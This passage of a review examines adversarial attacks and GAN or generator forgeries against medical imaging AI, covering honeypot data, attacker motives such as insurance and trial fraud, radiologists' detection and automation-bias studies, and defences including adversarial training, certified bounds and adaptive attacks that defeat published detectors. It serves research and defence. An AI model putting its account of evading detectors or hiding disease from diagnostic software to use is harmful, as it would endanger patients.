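Security researchers set up decoy servers to record who connects and what they try. Brüggemann and colleagues ran one for nine months, until August 2025, and logged 3,425 DICOM requests from 1,283 addresses. About 87% of the requests only checked that the server was working, and about 12% (some 420) searched for patients. Some of this traffic came from services that map the internet, such as Shodan, and the paper doesn't separate their searches from hostile ones.

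Yaben and colleagues ran two decoys for 324 days, until April 2026, and filtered the traffic more strictly. This left 15 attempts to list patient records, all from three sources, and nobody tried to download an image. Twelve of the attempts came from an address at an academic institution that describes its scans as harmless on its website.

They think that skilled attackers recognised the decoys and left, which is plausible because Shodan had labelled both as decoys. The decoys were also badly suited to catching someone who wants to change a scan. The decoy software mainly imitates the commands for finding and fetching images, and an attacker targeting a particular patient has no reason to visit a server that belongs to no hospital.

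### Official warnings

The US Department of Health and Human Services responded to CT-GAN within months, issuing a briefing titled *Medical Device Image Tampering* on 11 July 2019. The briefing describes software that can tamper with CT and MRI scanning equipment, which is slightly misleading because CT-GAN changes the images a scanner produces, not the scanner itself.

Most warnings concern ordinary software flaws. In 2018 the US Department of Homeland Security published flaws in Philips' Brilliance CT scanners that took little skill to exploit, according to Mirsky and colleagues. The most recent case is a PACS product. On 9 November 2026, Yesil (2026), in *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk*, reported a recall over a critical flaw that put patients' diagnostic records at risk. (A recall in the FDA's sense can be a correction, such as a software update, and needn't take the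 product off the market.)

A flaw in a shared component can affect many products at once. Yaben and colleagues found 1,477 exposed servers using DCMTK, a free toolkit that other imaging software builds on. A flaw that came to light in spring 2026 lets a remote attacker run their own code on a machine with the toolkit, even with the version that was the latest in January. Some operators updated soon afterwards, but Yaben and colleagues saw no similar burst of updates among the 700 servers running versions with a comparable flaw that had been public since 2022.

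These warnings show that intruders could get into imaging systems. They aren't evidence that anyone has used such a flaw to alter a scan.

### What the guideline authors say

The American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) published cybersecurity guidelines for imaging departments in 2025. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) describes a discussion of the guidelines by four of their authors at SIIM's 2026 meeting.

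Their main concern is ransomware, which locks a hospital's computers until it pays. The FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at US healthcare organisations in 2025, more than in any other critical sector. In the European Union, healthcare providers had at least 289 reported incidents in 2024, and ransomware accounted for an estimated 71% of those that disrupted patient care. (Yaben and colleagues give 309 incidents for 2023, so the European total doesn't appear to be rising.)

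Radiology is regarded as especially exposed because an image passes through many systems, from the order for the scan to the finished report. Reza Forghani, a neuroradiologist, warned about stolen passwords and about discs and USB sticks, which can bring malicious software into the hospital. Benoît Desjardins described people as the weakest part of any defence, because attackers can deceive them and they may be lax about the rules.

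AI is a smaller part of their account. Forghani said that AI systems can affect how a scanner reconstructs an image, add or remove artefacts, and distract radiologists from an accurate diagnosis. This description covers malfunctions as well as attacks. SIIM's *Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats*, a summary of a webinar on the guidelines, mentions AI applications, alongside scanners, PACS and cloud systems, among the technologies that create new risks to patient safety and data integrity.

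### The missing case

This evidence includes no confirmed adversarial attack on a model in clinical use. Po-Hao Chen, who chairs SIIM's security committee, said at the 2026 meeting that there are no published data on successful attacks against radiology departments specifically. Chen also said that such attacks have increased exponentially since 2000, but this is hard to establish without such data. Levy and colleagues argue that attacks on medical images are a tangible threat, but their evidence consists of stolen or exposed records and break-ins staged by researchers.

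Chen's remark and the breach totals do not replace a search of AI incident databases or of the device-problem reports that hospitals and manufacturers send to the FDA. Those records could include a case, but only if someone recognised it, and hospitals are poorly equipped to do that.

To prove that someone altered an image, a hospital needs the original or a way to verify its copy. The DICOM standard has long allowed scanners to attach digital signatures to images, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a PACS that used them. Without such a check, a successful attack looks like an ordinary mistake by the model. Even a very good model makes mistakes every week in a busy hospital, and a radiologist who disagrees with it will normally overrule it and move on.

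A rough calculation shows how little the silence rules out. Suppose there have been $N$ attacks, and that each has a probability $q$ of being noticed and published, independently of the others. The chance of hearing about none of them is

$$(1-q)^N.$$

If hospitals noticed half of all attacks, the chance that five attacks would all go unnoticed would be about 3%. If they noticed one in a hundred, that chance would be about 60% for 50 attacks and about 5% for 300. The true detection rate, $q$, is unknown, but it may be below one in a hundred where no one checks for tampering.

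The lack of reported cases is stronger evidence against some attacks than others. Ransomware attackers have to reveal the attack to demand payment, which is partly why ransomware appears so often in the statistics. An attacker who altered scans to extort money or frighten the public would also have to reveal it, so if this had happened often, some cases would probably be known. A dishonest clinic or company would try to hide its alterations, so those cases would be less likely to be reported.

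### Who would alter an image, and why

Finlayson and colleagues were mostly concerned with dishonest insiders. They cite estimates that medical fraud costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and describe a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. Such a doctor could use adversarial noise to get past an insurer's model and make the fraud nearly impossible to detect by choosing borderline cases, because an expert reviewing the image couldn't be certain that the model was wrong.

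Finlayson and colleagues' example from drug development involves more money. Cancer drug trials often use CT scans to measure whether tumours shrink. If a regulator accepted a model's measurements, the company running the trial could alter the scans so that the tumours measured smaller. It could publish the altered scans, since they would look normal. They cite a median revenue of $1.67 billion per cancer drug four years after approval.

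Insurers could cheat as well. An insurer that had to pay for eye surgery whenever a model confirmed diabetic retinopathy could add noise to mildly positive images to reduce the number of operations.

Mirsky and colleagues also consider outsiders. An attacker might add cancer to a politician's scan so that the politician withdraws from an election, sabotage a rival's research, or murder a patient by hiding a disease. Criminals might alter a few scans and demand payment to reveal which ones, a threat that Levy and colleagues also describe. The table compares some of these scenarios.

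| Aim | Who alters the image | Is a break-in necessary? | Who has to be fooled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for needless surgery | The doctor who took it | No | The insurer's model |
| A better trial result | The company running the trial | No | The model that measures tumours |
| Fewer operations to pay for | The insurer | No | The model that confirms the disease |
| A false disability claim | The patient | Usually | Doctors and the insurer |
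| A politician's withdrawal | An outsider | Yes | Doctors and the politician |
| Ransom for altered scans | A criminal | Yes | The hospital's doctors |

In the first three rows, the attacker already has the image, so evidence about hospital security hardly matters. Adversarial noise also works best in these cases, because it only has to fool a model. But they depend on insurers and regulators letting a model decide, which was still a prediction when Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2018. In the last three rows, people have to believe the image, so the attacker would want a forgery such as CT-GAN's.

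### Simpler ways to do the same harm

An intruder who can change images in a hospital can usually do other things. Someone who wants money can use ransomware, which criminals already know how to profit from, and someone who wants to cause a wrong diagnosis can change the report. The passwords that Mirsky and colleagues collected in ten minutes might have been enough to change reports.

Brüggemann and colleagues found another possible route in HL7, a protocol that hospitals use to send patient data and diagnoses between their systems as text. Editing a line of text takes far less skill than computing an adversarial image. They found 917 HL7 services on the open internet, and only 14 showed any sign of checking who a message came from. They didn't try to change any data, but they assume that an attacker could do so on almost all of the services, since HL7 exists mainly to send and update records.

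An intruder on the network could also change the model's output on its way back, without altering the image. This works every time and requires no weights, surrogate model or queries.

The usual reply is that altered images are harder to trace than altered reports or model answers. A false report contradicts the image, so anyone who rechecks the image can see that something is wrong. If an intruder has changed the model's answer, the hospital can rerun the model on the stored image and get a different result. But if the stored image is adversarial, the model gives the same wrong answer each time, and investigators would probably conclude that the model is bad at this kind of case.

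This reply is strong for fraud, where the perpetrator has to pass an audit and may want to repeat the fraud hundreds of times, but weaker for an intruder who wants to harm a patient. If a radiologist also reads the scan, a forgery works better for the intruder because it hides the disease from both the radiologist and the model.

Even in breast screening where no radiologist looks at the examinations that the software reports as normal, forging the image to remove a tumour may be safer for the attacker than adding adversarial noise. If the patient later develops symptoms and a doctor goes back to the old mammogram, the doctor may see a tumour that the noise hid only from the software, and the hospital may ask why the software missed it. With the tumour painted out, the old image looks healthy and the cancer appears to have grown since.

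## Studies of whether clinicians notice, and what follows for patients

Whether an altered image harms a patient depends on how the people using it respond. A radiologist can catch adversarial noise by noticing either the alteration or that the model's answer doesn't fit the image, but can catch a forgery only by noticing the alteration. Most studies of clinicians have used forgeries.

### Forged mammograms

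Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, tested a classifier and five radiologists on the same kind of forged mammograms. The study used 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had breast cancer. They trained the classifier on images from 80% of the women, and it reached an AUC of 0.82 on a separate test set. They also trained two GANs, one to insert cancerous tissue into healthy mammograms and one to replace cancers with healthy-looking tissue.

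| Forgery | Real images the model got right | Forged versions that changed its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer removed | 44 of 74 | 42 of 44 (95.5%) |
| Cancer inserted | 319 of 364 | 209 of 319 (65.5%) |
| Both | 363 of 438 | 251 of 363 (69.1%) |

The model missed 30 of the 74 real cancers, so it already tended to classify images as cancer-free, which probably made it easier for forgeries that removed a cancer to succeed. It mostly classified the altered images correctly by what they now showed, so it's slightly odd to say that the forgeries fooled it. When Zhou and colleagues scored it against the labels the forger intended, its AUC was 0.94, higher than on real images. The GANs trained against a network of nearly the same design as the classifier, so another model might respond differently.

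The five radiologists, all working in breast imaging, judged only whether each mammogram was real or fake. They first looked at 100 images that they knew were real. They then judged another 100 without knowing that these were all real too, and three of the five judged only 53% to 60% of them to be real. Next came 436 images, half of them forged. For training, each radiologist then studied 100 sets of images, with no further explanation. Each set showed a real image, its forged version and the difference between the two. Finally, they judged 440 new images.

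| Experience | Forgeries recognised before training | Forgeries recognised after | Real images recognised before | Real images recognised after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

After the training, two readers were clearly better at recognising forgeries and one was clearly worse. The averages changed little, rising from 46% to 49% for forgeries and falling from 83% to 78% for real images. Zhou and colleagues still think the training showed promise.

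Even the best reader would struggle to spot forgeries in practice, because nearly every mammogram is real. If one image in 10,000 were a forgery, a radiologist who recognises 70% of forgeries and 95% of real images would raise about 500 false alarms in 10,000 images and still have a 30% chance of missing the forgery.

The study doesn't show how many of these radiologists would have made a wrong diagnosis. In *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN*, Becker, Jendele and colleagues (2018) had asked three radiologists both how likely cancer was and whether software had modified the image. With very small images (256 by 256 pixels), only one radiologist's diagnoses were noticeably worse when the images had been modified. That radiologist's AUC, measured against the patient's true condition, fell from 0.85 to 0.63, though the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.06).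 None of the three was good at identifying the modified images.

With images of 512 by 408 pixels, all three radiologists diagnosed cancer less accurately on modified images (AUCs of 0.59 to 0.69) than on originals (0.77 to 0.84). However, they could now identify the modified images almost every time, because the GAN left grid-like marks and they had learned from the first round what to expect. They also still tended to rate the women who really had cancer as more suspicious, whereas perfect forgeries would have reversed that ranking and pushed the AUC far below 0.5.

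Forged mammograms had improved by 2021. The images in the later study had more than eleven times as many pixels as those in the earlier one, yet four of the five readers recognised about half of the forgeries or fewer. Neither study used mammograms at full clinical resolution. In a study of lung CT by Mirsky and colleagues, radiologists nearly always gave the diagnosis the forger wanted.

### X-rays from image generators

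Those forgers had to train their own GANs, but now anyone can ask a general-purpose image generator for an X-ray. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (Radiological Society of North America, 2026) describes a test in which Mickael Tordjman and colleagues showed 17 radiologists a total of 264 X-rays, half of them generated.

The radiologists first rated the technical quality of real and ChatGPT-generated images without knowing the study's purpose. Asked afterward whether they had noticed anything unusual, 41% mentioned AI-generated images. Once they knew that some images were fake, they classified 75% of the images correctly on average, and individual scores for the ChatGPT images ranged from 58% to 92%. Years of experience made no difference. The radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and fake images, according to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*,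 so the fakes conveyed the intended disease about as well as real X-rays do.

The ChatGPT images came from GPT-4o, and newer generators' images seem harder to detect. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mixed 320 real X-rays with 1,280 generated by OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Google's gemini-3-pro-image-preview. Four radiologists recognised 45.0% of the generated images and wrongly suspected 7.6% of the real ones. They knew they were looking for fakes, so they would probably detect fewer in routine work.

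The radiologists recognised 56.1% of the generator's images when it worked from a written description alone, but 34.0% when it also received a real, normal X-ray to add the disease to. Collapsed lungs were the easiest of the four diseases to catch, but the radiologists still missed 58% of those the generators had added to a normal X-ray.

These results matter for fraud, such as a false injury claim, but they say little about adversarial images.

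### Can clinicians see adversarial noise?

Tests of clinicians on adversarial noise are much rarer and smaller. Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021), in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, tested one pathologist on 20 pictures of breast tissue containing tumour cells and on versions altered so that a model no longer detected the tumour. The pathologist labelled each version twice, and found tumour in 17 of the 20 clean pictures one time and 18 the other, and in 18 of the 20 altered pictures both times. The noise therefore made no difference to the pathologist's diagnosis. Foote and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, but they didn't ask whether the pathologist could see them.

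Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, tested whether a doctor could see adversarial noise. They added it to three pictures of kidney tumours at 50 strengths (ε) each, and one doctor said whether any was visible. The doctor's threshold was about ε = 0.19 for noise computed on a ResNet and 0.13 for noise computed on a transformer. The ResNet's AUC had already fallen from 0.960 to 0.429 at ε = 0.0015, less than a hundredth of the doctor's threshold.

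That gap is hard to take literally, though it seems to favour an attacker. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.19 is 48 grey levels, so the attack probably used much less than its limit. On the same scale, 0.0015 is less than half a grey level, which an ordinary image file would round away. In Bortsova and colleagues' transfer study, the lead authors could see faint changes in X-rays at about two and a half grey levels.

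Other papers leave readers to judge from printed images whether the changes are visible. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, call a pattern of up to 20 units per pixel (apparently grey levels) visually imperceptible, and show tissue images with and without it. Ghosh and colleagues, by contrast, asked three medical interns, who could apparently often see the changes.

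### When the model's answer is wrong

None of these tests showed the clinician the model's wrong answer alongside the altered image. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an expert may easily catch a noise attack, because the model's answer won't match the image. Experiments with wrong AI answers suggest this is too optimistic. People tend to rely too much on automated answers and discount evidence against them, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

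Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, ran the experiment that most resembles an attack. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first reading was unaided. In the other three, each X-ray had a "normal" or "abnormal" label that supposedly came from an AI program. The researchers had actually chosen the labels themselves and deliberately made 12 of them wrong.

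| Condition | Missed cancers, among four labelled "normal" | Needless scans, among eight healthy patients labelled "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI answer stays in the patient's record | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI answer doesn't stay in the record | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI answer stays, with boxes around suspicious areas | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The unaided radiologists hardly ever missed those four cancers, so the wrong labels made radiologists overlook something they could normally see. An adversarial image puts radiologists in the same situation. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from five radiologists and four X-rays, or 20 readings per condition. The researchers excluded a sixth radiologist, who had seen through the cover story. The radiologists also knew that no patient would be harmed by a mistake.

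A larger experiment found an even bigger gap. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. They saw suggested categories presented as coming from an AI system, which were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of images when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

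The comparison isn't with unaided reading, so part of that gap is the benefit of a correct suggestion. The review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used a commercial product. Ten readers from the English breast-screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. For the 14 cancers that the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. But among the 14 healthy women whom the software had wrongly flagged, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. The readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone the second time, which would explain some of both changes.

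These cancers were also harder to see than those in Bernstein's study, since the readers missed many of them unaided. A radiologist would have a better chance of spotting an obvious cancer that an attacker had hidden from the software. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers advise vendors to concentrate on reducing misses, because readers may dismiss false alarms. If that holds generally, attacks that hide disease are more dangerous than attacks that fake it. Koga and Takemoto mostly failed to hide disease when they could only query the model.

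Other studies have found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), wrong AI feedback on X-rays lowered readers' accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI assistance in which pathologists abandoned a correct diagnosis for the model's wrong one in 12 of 5,264 assisted readings (0.2%). In 477 readings, they changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one.

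But the model was wrong in only 120 of those readings. In 93 of them the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the model's error, but in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. In the other 12 the pathologist switched from right to wrong. In the remaining 27 of the 120, the pathologist didn't follow the model. Even if the pathologist had been right without AI in all 27, the model's errors changed 12 of 39 correct diagnoses, or 31%, which is close to Bernstein's result. The overall harm was small because the model was rarely wrong, and an attacker who can make it wrong for a chosen patient removes that protection.

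Clinicians who read an image correctly may still follow wrong AI output. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee radiologists assessed breast images alongside wrong AI risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right BI-RADS category, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI.

### An illustration: a collapsed lung marked "normal"

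In this invented example, a patient arrives at an emergency department with chest pain. The X-ray shows a large pneumothorax, but the model marks the image "normal". A small pneumothorax often heals without treatment, but with a large one, trapped air can sometimes press on the heart and the other lung, which can kill quickly. The waiting times and hospital numbers below are assumptions.

If the model only sorts the queue, a radiologist will still read the X-ray. But if 40 others are ahead of it and each takes three minutes, the patient waits two hours. Until then, the emergency doctor is most likely to catch the model's error, by looking at the X-ray or listening to the patient's chest. But the doctor may take the low priority as a sign that nothing is wrong.

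An ordinary model error would more often involve a small pneumothorax (collapsed lung) with a faint edge, for which a two-hour delay usually matters less, whereas an attacker can pick a patient with a large one. Across the hospital, ordinary errors probably matter more, since a model that misses 5% of 400 collapsed lungs a year misses 20 without any attacker. An attacker could also make the queue useless by causing the model to mark every X-ray as urgent, but the staff would soon notice.

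If the model is a second reader, the radiologist already has the X-ray open and can overrule the model. Bernstein's figures suggest that for every 100 attacks that fool the model, radiologists would miss 18 to 30 more patients than they would unaided. The number may well be lower for a large collapsed lung, which is usually easy to see. The radiologist may also have a side view of the chest, which most chest X-ray software ignores, according to *Navigating the Spectrum*. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a further precaution, in which the radiologist records an impression of the image before seeing the AI's answer.

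When a model misses a collapsed lung without any attack, the cause may be a faint lung edge that the radiologist also misses. Adversarial noise doesn't make the lung harder for a person to see, so the radiologist is more likely to catch the error, but would probably blame a bad model rather than an attack. If the attacker instead makes a healthy lung look collapsed to the model, the worst outcome is that a doctor puts a chest tube into a patient who doesn't need one.

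The last possibility is that the software files the report itself. No radiologist looks at the X-ray, and the emergency doctor receives a report marked "normal". Unless that doctor checks the image or doubts the report, the patient may go home, and the error is discovered only if the patient gets worse. A hospital that rechecks a random 5% of reports would have only a 5% chance of rechecking this one.

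A vendor can reduce ordinary errors by letting the software report only the X-rays it is most confident about and sending the rest to a radiologist. A large pneumothorax would then rarely get a "normal" report by accident. This limit may not stop an attacker, because adversarial noise can make the model fully confident in its wrong answer, as it did in Finlayson and colleagues' experiments.

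## Tests of defences

A vendor can try to make its model answer correctly on adversarial images, or to catch those images before anyone acts on the answer. It can train the model on adversarial images, run a detector alongside it, clean each image before analysis, combine the answers of several models, or prove that small changes to an image can't alter the answer. A hospital can also digitally sign each image file to detect whether anyone has changed it.

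### Training on adversarial images

Unlike ordinary training, adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after the worst change within the limit:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{|\delta|\leq\varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i).$$

Adversarial training trains a model on images altered to maximise its loss. Developers can't find this maximum exactly for a deep network, so they approximate it with a few steps of projected gradient descent, which makes training slower. In *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, training time rose by a factor of about 1.8 and the success rate of attacks fell by 58%.

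Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021), in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, tried adversarial training on three models that distinguish cancer from other tissue, one each for lung nodules on CT, mammograms and brain MRI. All three were VGG-16 networks pretrained on other images. During adversarial training, half of the images in each batch were adversarial. The table shows accuracy, with projected gradient descent as the attack.

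| | CT | Mammography | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.4% | 76.4% | 93.6% |
| Ordinary model, ε = 0.002 | 26.9% | 27.7% | 24.3% |
| Ordinary model, ε = 0.004 | 25.6% | 23.9% | 6.4% |
| Adversarially trained model, ε = 0.002 | 67.7% | 63.4% | 87.2% |

If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the supplement indicates, 0.002 is about half a grey level out of 255.

The 6.4% accuracy for MRI under attack is exactly 100% minus the original accuracy. The attack seems to have reversed every answer, so the few correct ones were for images the model had got wrong before. With two labels, a low score under attack doesn't mean the model still recognises some of the cancers.

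The recovery is large, but Joel and colleagues call adversarial training only a partial solution. It worked less well against larger changes, and training with too large an ε stopped the models from learning. It also isn't clear whether they computed new adversarial images against the retrained models. If they reused the old ones, the true recovery is smaller. Joel and colleagues also cite a study by Hirano and colleagues in which adversarial training generally didn't help models for skin images, retinal scans and chest X-rays.

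The attack can also help identify images that the model is likely to get wrong. The images whose answers changed most easily were often ones that the model got wrong even without an attack. Accuracy was four to six percentage points higher when the most sensitive fifth of the test images was removed. A hospital could send these sensitive images to a radiologist.

### What it costs on ordinary images

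Joel and colleagues give no table of how the retrained models did on unaltered images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) measured this on five medical image collections in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 12 percentage points, with the largest fall on tissue slides, from 88.6% to 76.1%. Under a strong attack with ε = 4/255, the adversarially trained models got 57% to 74% of images right, while ordinary models got practically none. All the images were 32 by 32 pixels, so the loss of accuracy at clinical resolution could be quite different.

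Another of their experiments suggests why the defence reduces accuracy. They altered each training image so that an ordinary model misclassified it as another, randomly chosen class, then labelled it as that class. To a specialist, the results would look like normal images with the wrong labels. Yet a new model trained on them classified 59.2% of unaltered tissue images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. The faint patterns that adversarial attacks exploit therefore carry real diagnostic information, which a model loses when it learns to ignore them.

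That information is also easily lost. When Mouton and colleagues blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded the tissue images, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 24.9% and the adversarially trained model's to 45.8%. The adversarially trained models did better on degraded images in four of the five collections. A vendor whose customers have older scanners might therefore want adversarial training even if it expects no attacks.

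Adversarial training may reduce accuracy less when there is more training data. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, found that it clearly reduced accuracy on small CT and MRI collections, but had a smaller effect on 191,027 chest X-rays. They then gave the network two sets of normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through it, and used one set for clean images and the other for adversarial ones. With this change, accuracy no longer differed significantly from that of an ordinarily trained model, although the model did slightly worse on some diseases in X-rays from another source.

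It is less clear that a hospital could have both accuracy and robustness, because the network has to use one set of layers or the other, and nobody knows in advance which images an attacker has altered. Han and colleagues say that the layers for clean images stay accurate because they avoid the smoothing that adversarial training produces, and that this smoothing makes a model robust.

The method also made maps of the model's sensitivity better at pointing to the disease on X-rays. Six radiologists rated the maps on this from 0 to 5, and the average was 0.57 for the ordinary model and 2.69 for the adversarially trained one with two sets of layers.

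In a mammography study from the University of Pittsburgh, adversarial training made a model worse at reading real images. Carey reports in *New AI training strategies stiffen defense against adversarial attacks* that Degan Hao, Shandong Wu and colleagues trained the model on forged mammograms so that it would resist forgeries. Its AUC reached 0.999 on forged images but fell from 0.668 to 0.412 on real ones, which is worse than chance. Tests on forged images alone would have missed this drop. The model had probably learned to detect traces left by the forging software, which gave away the label.

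In the same study, routine adversarial training barely helped against adversarial noise. It raised the AUC under attack from 0.588 to 0.596 but lowered the AUC without attack from 0.692 to 0.657. The researchers' own version did better, with 0.637 under attack and 0.683 without.

### Certified bounds

A certified bound is a proof that no change up to a given size can alter the model's answer for a particular image.

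For the logistic pneumonia model in the earlier worked example, a short calculation proves that small enough pixel changes cannot alter the healthy patient's result. Changing each of the 65,536 pixels by at most ε moves the score by at most $65{,}536 \times 0.005 \times \varepsilon$, or about $328\varepsilon$. The patient's score was 1.99 below the point where the answer changes, so no attack can succeed unless ε is more than $1.99/328 = 0.006$, or about one and a half grey levels.

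Deep networks have no such simple formula. One common method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes the most frequent answer. Suppose there are two labels, the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of noisy copies get the top answer. That answer then holds for every alteration $\delta$ with

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

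where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

The guarantee is of little use unless the noise is strong. With $\sigma = 0.25$ (64 grey levels) and $p = 0.99$, the right-hand side is 0.58, which is only two-thirds of a grey level per pixel when spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The model has to classify images containing noise about a hundred times as strong as that, which could easily hide a faint nodule. It also has to analyse each image many times.

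A certificate doesn't cover changes larger than its bound, even if people can't see them. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack by Ghiasi and colleagues that makes such changes to an image, which then receives a new certificate for the wrong answer.

### Attackers who know the defence

Detectors check the image or the network's internal activity for signs that someone has altered the image. They don't affect the model's accuracy, but they raise false alarms. Cleaning removes noise from the image before it reaches the model, and may also remove fine detail. Combining several models usually increases computing time more than it reduces accuracy.

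All three can look excellent against an attacker who doesn't know about them. An adaptive attack treats the defence as part of the target. If a detector gives an image a suspicion score $D$, for example, the attacker looks for the alteration that maximises

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \lambda\, D(x+\delta),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much weight to put on avoiding detection. If the detector's gradient is hard to compute, the attacker can use a simpler function that behaves similarly. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker can average over many samples of noise.

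Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined 13 general-purpose defences from leading machine-learning conferences and defeated all of them. The designers of nearly all these defences had already run adaptive attacks, but often reused one that had beaten an older defence. One defence combined a new kind of neuron with adversarial training, and its designers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack. A better attack cut this to 0.16%, so the new neurons had undone the benefit of the adversarial training.

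Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. They argue that designers must show that their defence survives a serious attempt to break it, but don't claim that the ideas behind these defences are worthless.

Adversarial training is one of the few defences that still help under this kind of testing, according to *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024). One reason may be that it adds no separate component for the attacker to get around. An ordinary gradient attack on the retrained model therefore targets the whole defence.

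### Five medical defences

Levy and colleagues ran the same kind of test on five published defences for medical imaging. They rebuilt each one, checked that it performed about as well against the original attack as its designers had reported, and designed a new attack that stayed within the designers' limit on pixel changes.

Two of the defences use detectors. MGM records the typical activity in the network's last hidden layer on clean images and flags any image whose activity is far from it. GMM does this separately for each diagnosis and adds adversarial training. Ma and colleagues' detectors relied on a signal similar to MGM's. The other defences are an ensemble that averages the predictions of several networks, a denoiser built into the model, and a network with extra radial basis function (RBF) layers, which are meant to make it less linear.

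The table gives accuracy, except in the last two rows, which give the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one (100 is perfect).

| Defence | Images | No attack | Original attack, no defence | Original attack, with defence | Adaptive attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGM detector | Chest X-ray | 95.2 | 0 | 90.4 | 4 |
| Ensemble | Lung CT | 84.7 | 0 | 80.4 | 0 |
| Denoiser | Chest X-ray | 85.5 | 30.1 | 43.2 | 3 |
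| RBF layers | Chest X-ray | 84.6 | 62.3 | 50 | 22.9 |
| GMM | Chest X-ray | 79.5 | 0 | 45.4 | 19.4 |
| GMM | Retinal scan | 99 | 0 | 52.1 | 14.1 |
| RBF layers | Brain MRI, outlines | 82.9 | 23.9 | 39.8 | 18.5 |
| RBF layers | Skin, outlines | 77.6 | 43.9 | 83.3 | 22.1 |

The MGM figures probably measure detection rather than diagnosis. Levy and colleagues set the detector to flag 5% of clean images, so 95.2% appears to be the share of clean images it let through, and 4% the share of adversarial images it caught. Its AUC for telling the two apart fell from 0.969 to 0, so the detector scored every adversarial image as more normal than every clean one. A detector that also flagged suspiciously normal images might catch this attack, but an attacker who knew this would aim for an average score instead.

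Levy and colleagues fooled the whole ensemble just as easily by computing a one-step alteration for each network separately and averaging the results.

The denoiser's designers had claimed protection only against attackers without the weights, so Levy and colleagues attacked it through surrogate models with the same architecture. They then tested "the most effective" adversarial samples on the real target. The 3% result is fair if that phrase means the best version of each image, but if it means the images that worked best, the denoiser would do better on a typical image.

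GMM and the RBF layers partly resisted the attacks, because their gradients were harder to compute. But the chest X-ray tasks have only two labels, so an accuracy of 19% or 23% is worse than random guessing.

Two of the five defences tested differed slightly from the published versions. For the ensemble, Levy and colleagues used ResNet-20 networks because the original networks did poorly on the available scans, and they replaced the designers' private CT images with a public collection. For the RBF defence, they used a ResNet-34 after failing to get the designers' code or a reply from them.

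The RBF results are the least convincing. On chest X-rays, the model did worse under the original attack with the defence than without it. On skin images, the defended model scored higher under attack than on clean images. These odd results suggest that the rebuilt defence didn't work as its designers intended. The MGM, GMM and denoiser results are better evidence, since those defences kept their published architectures.

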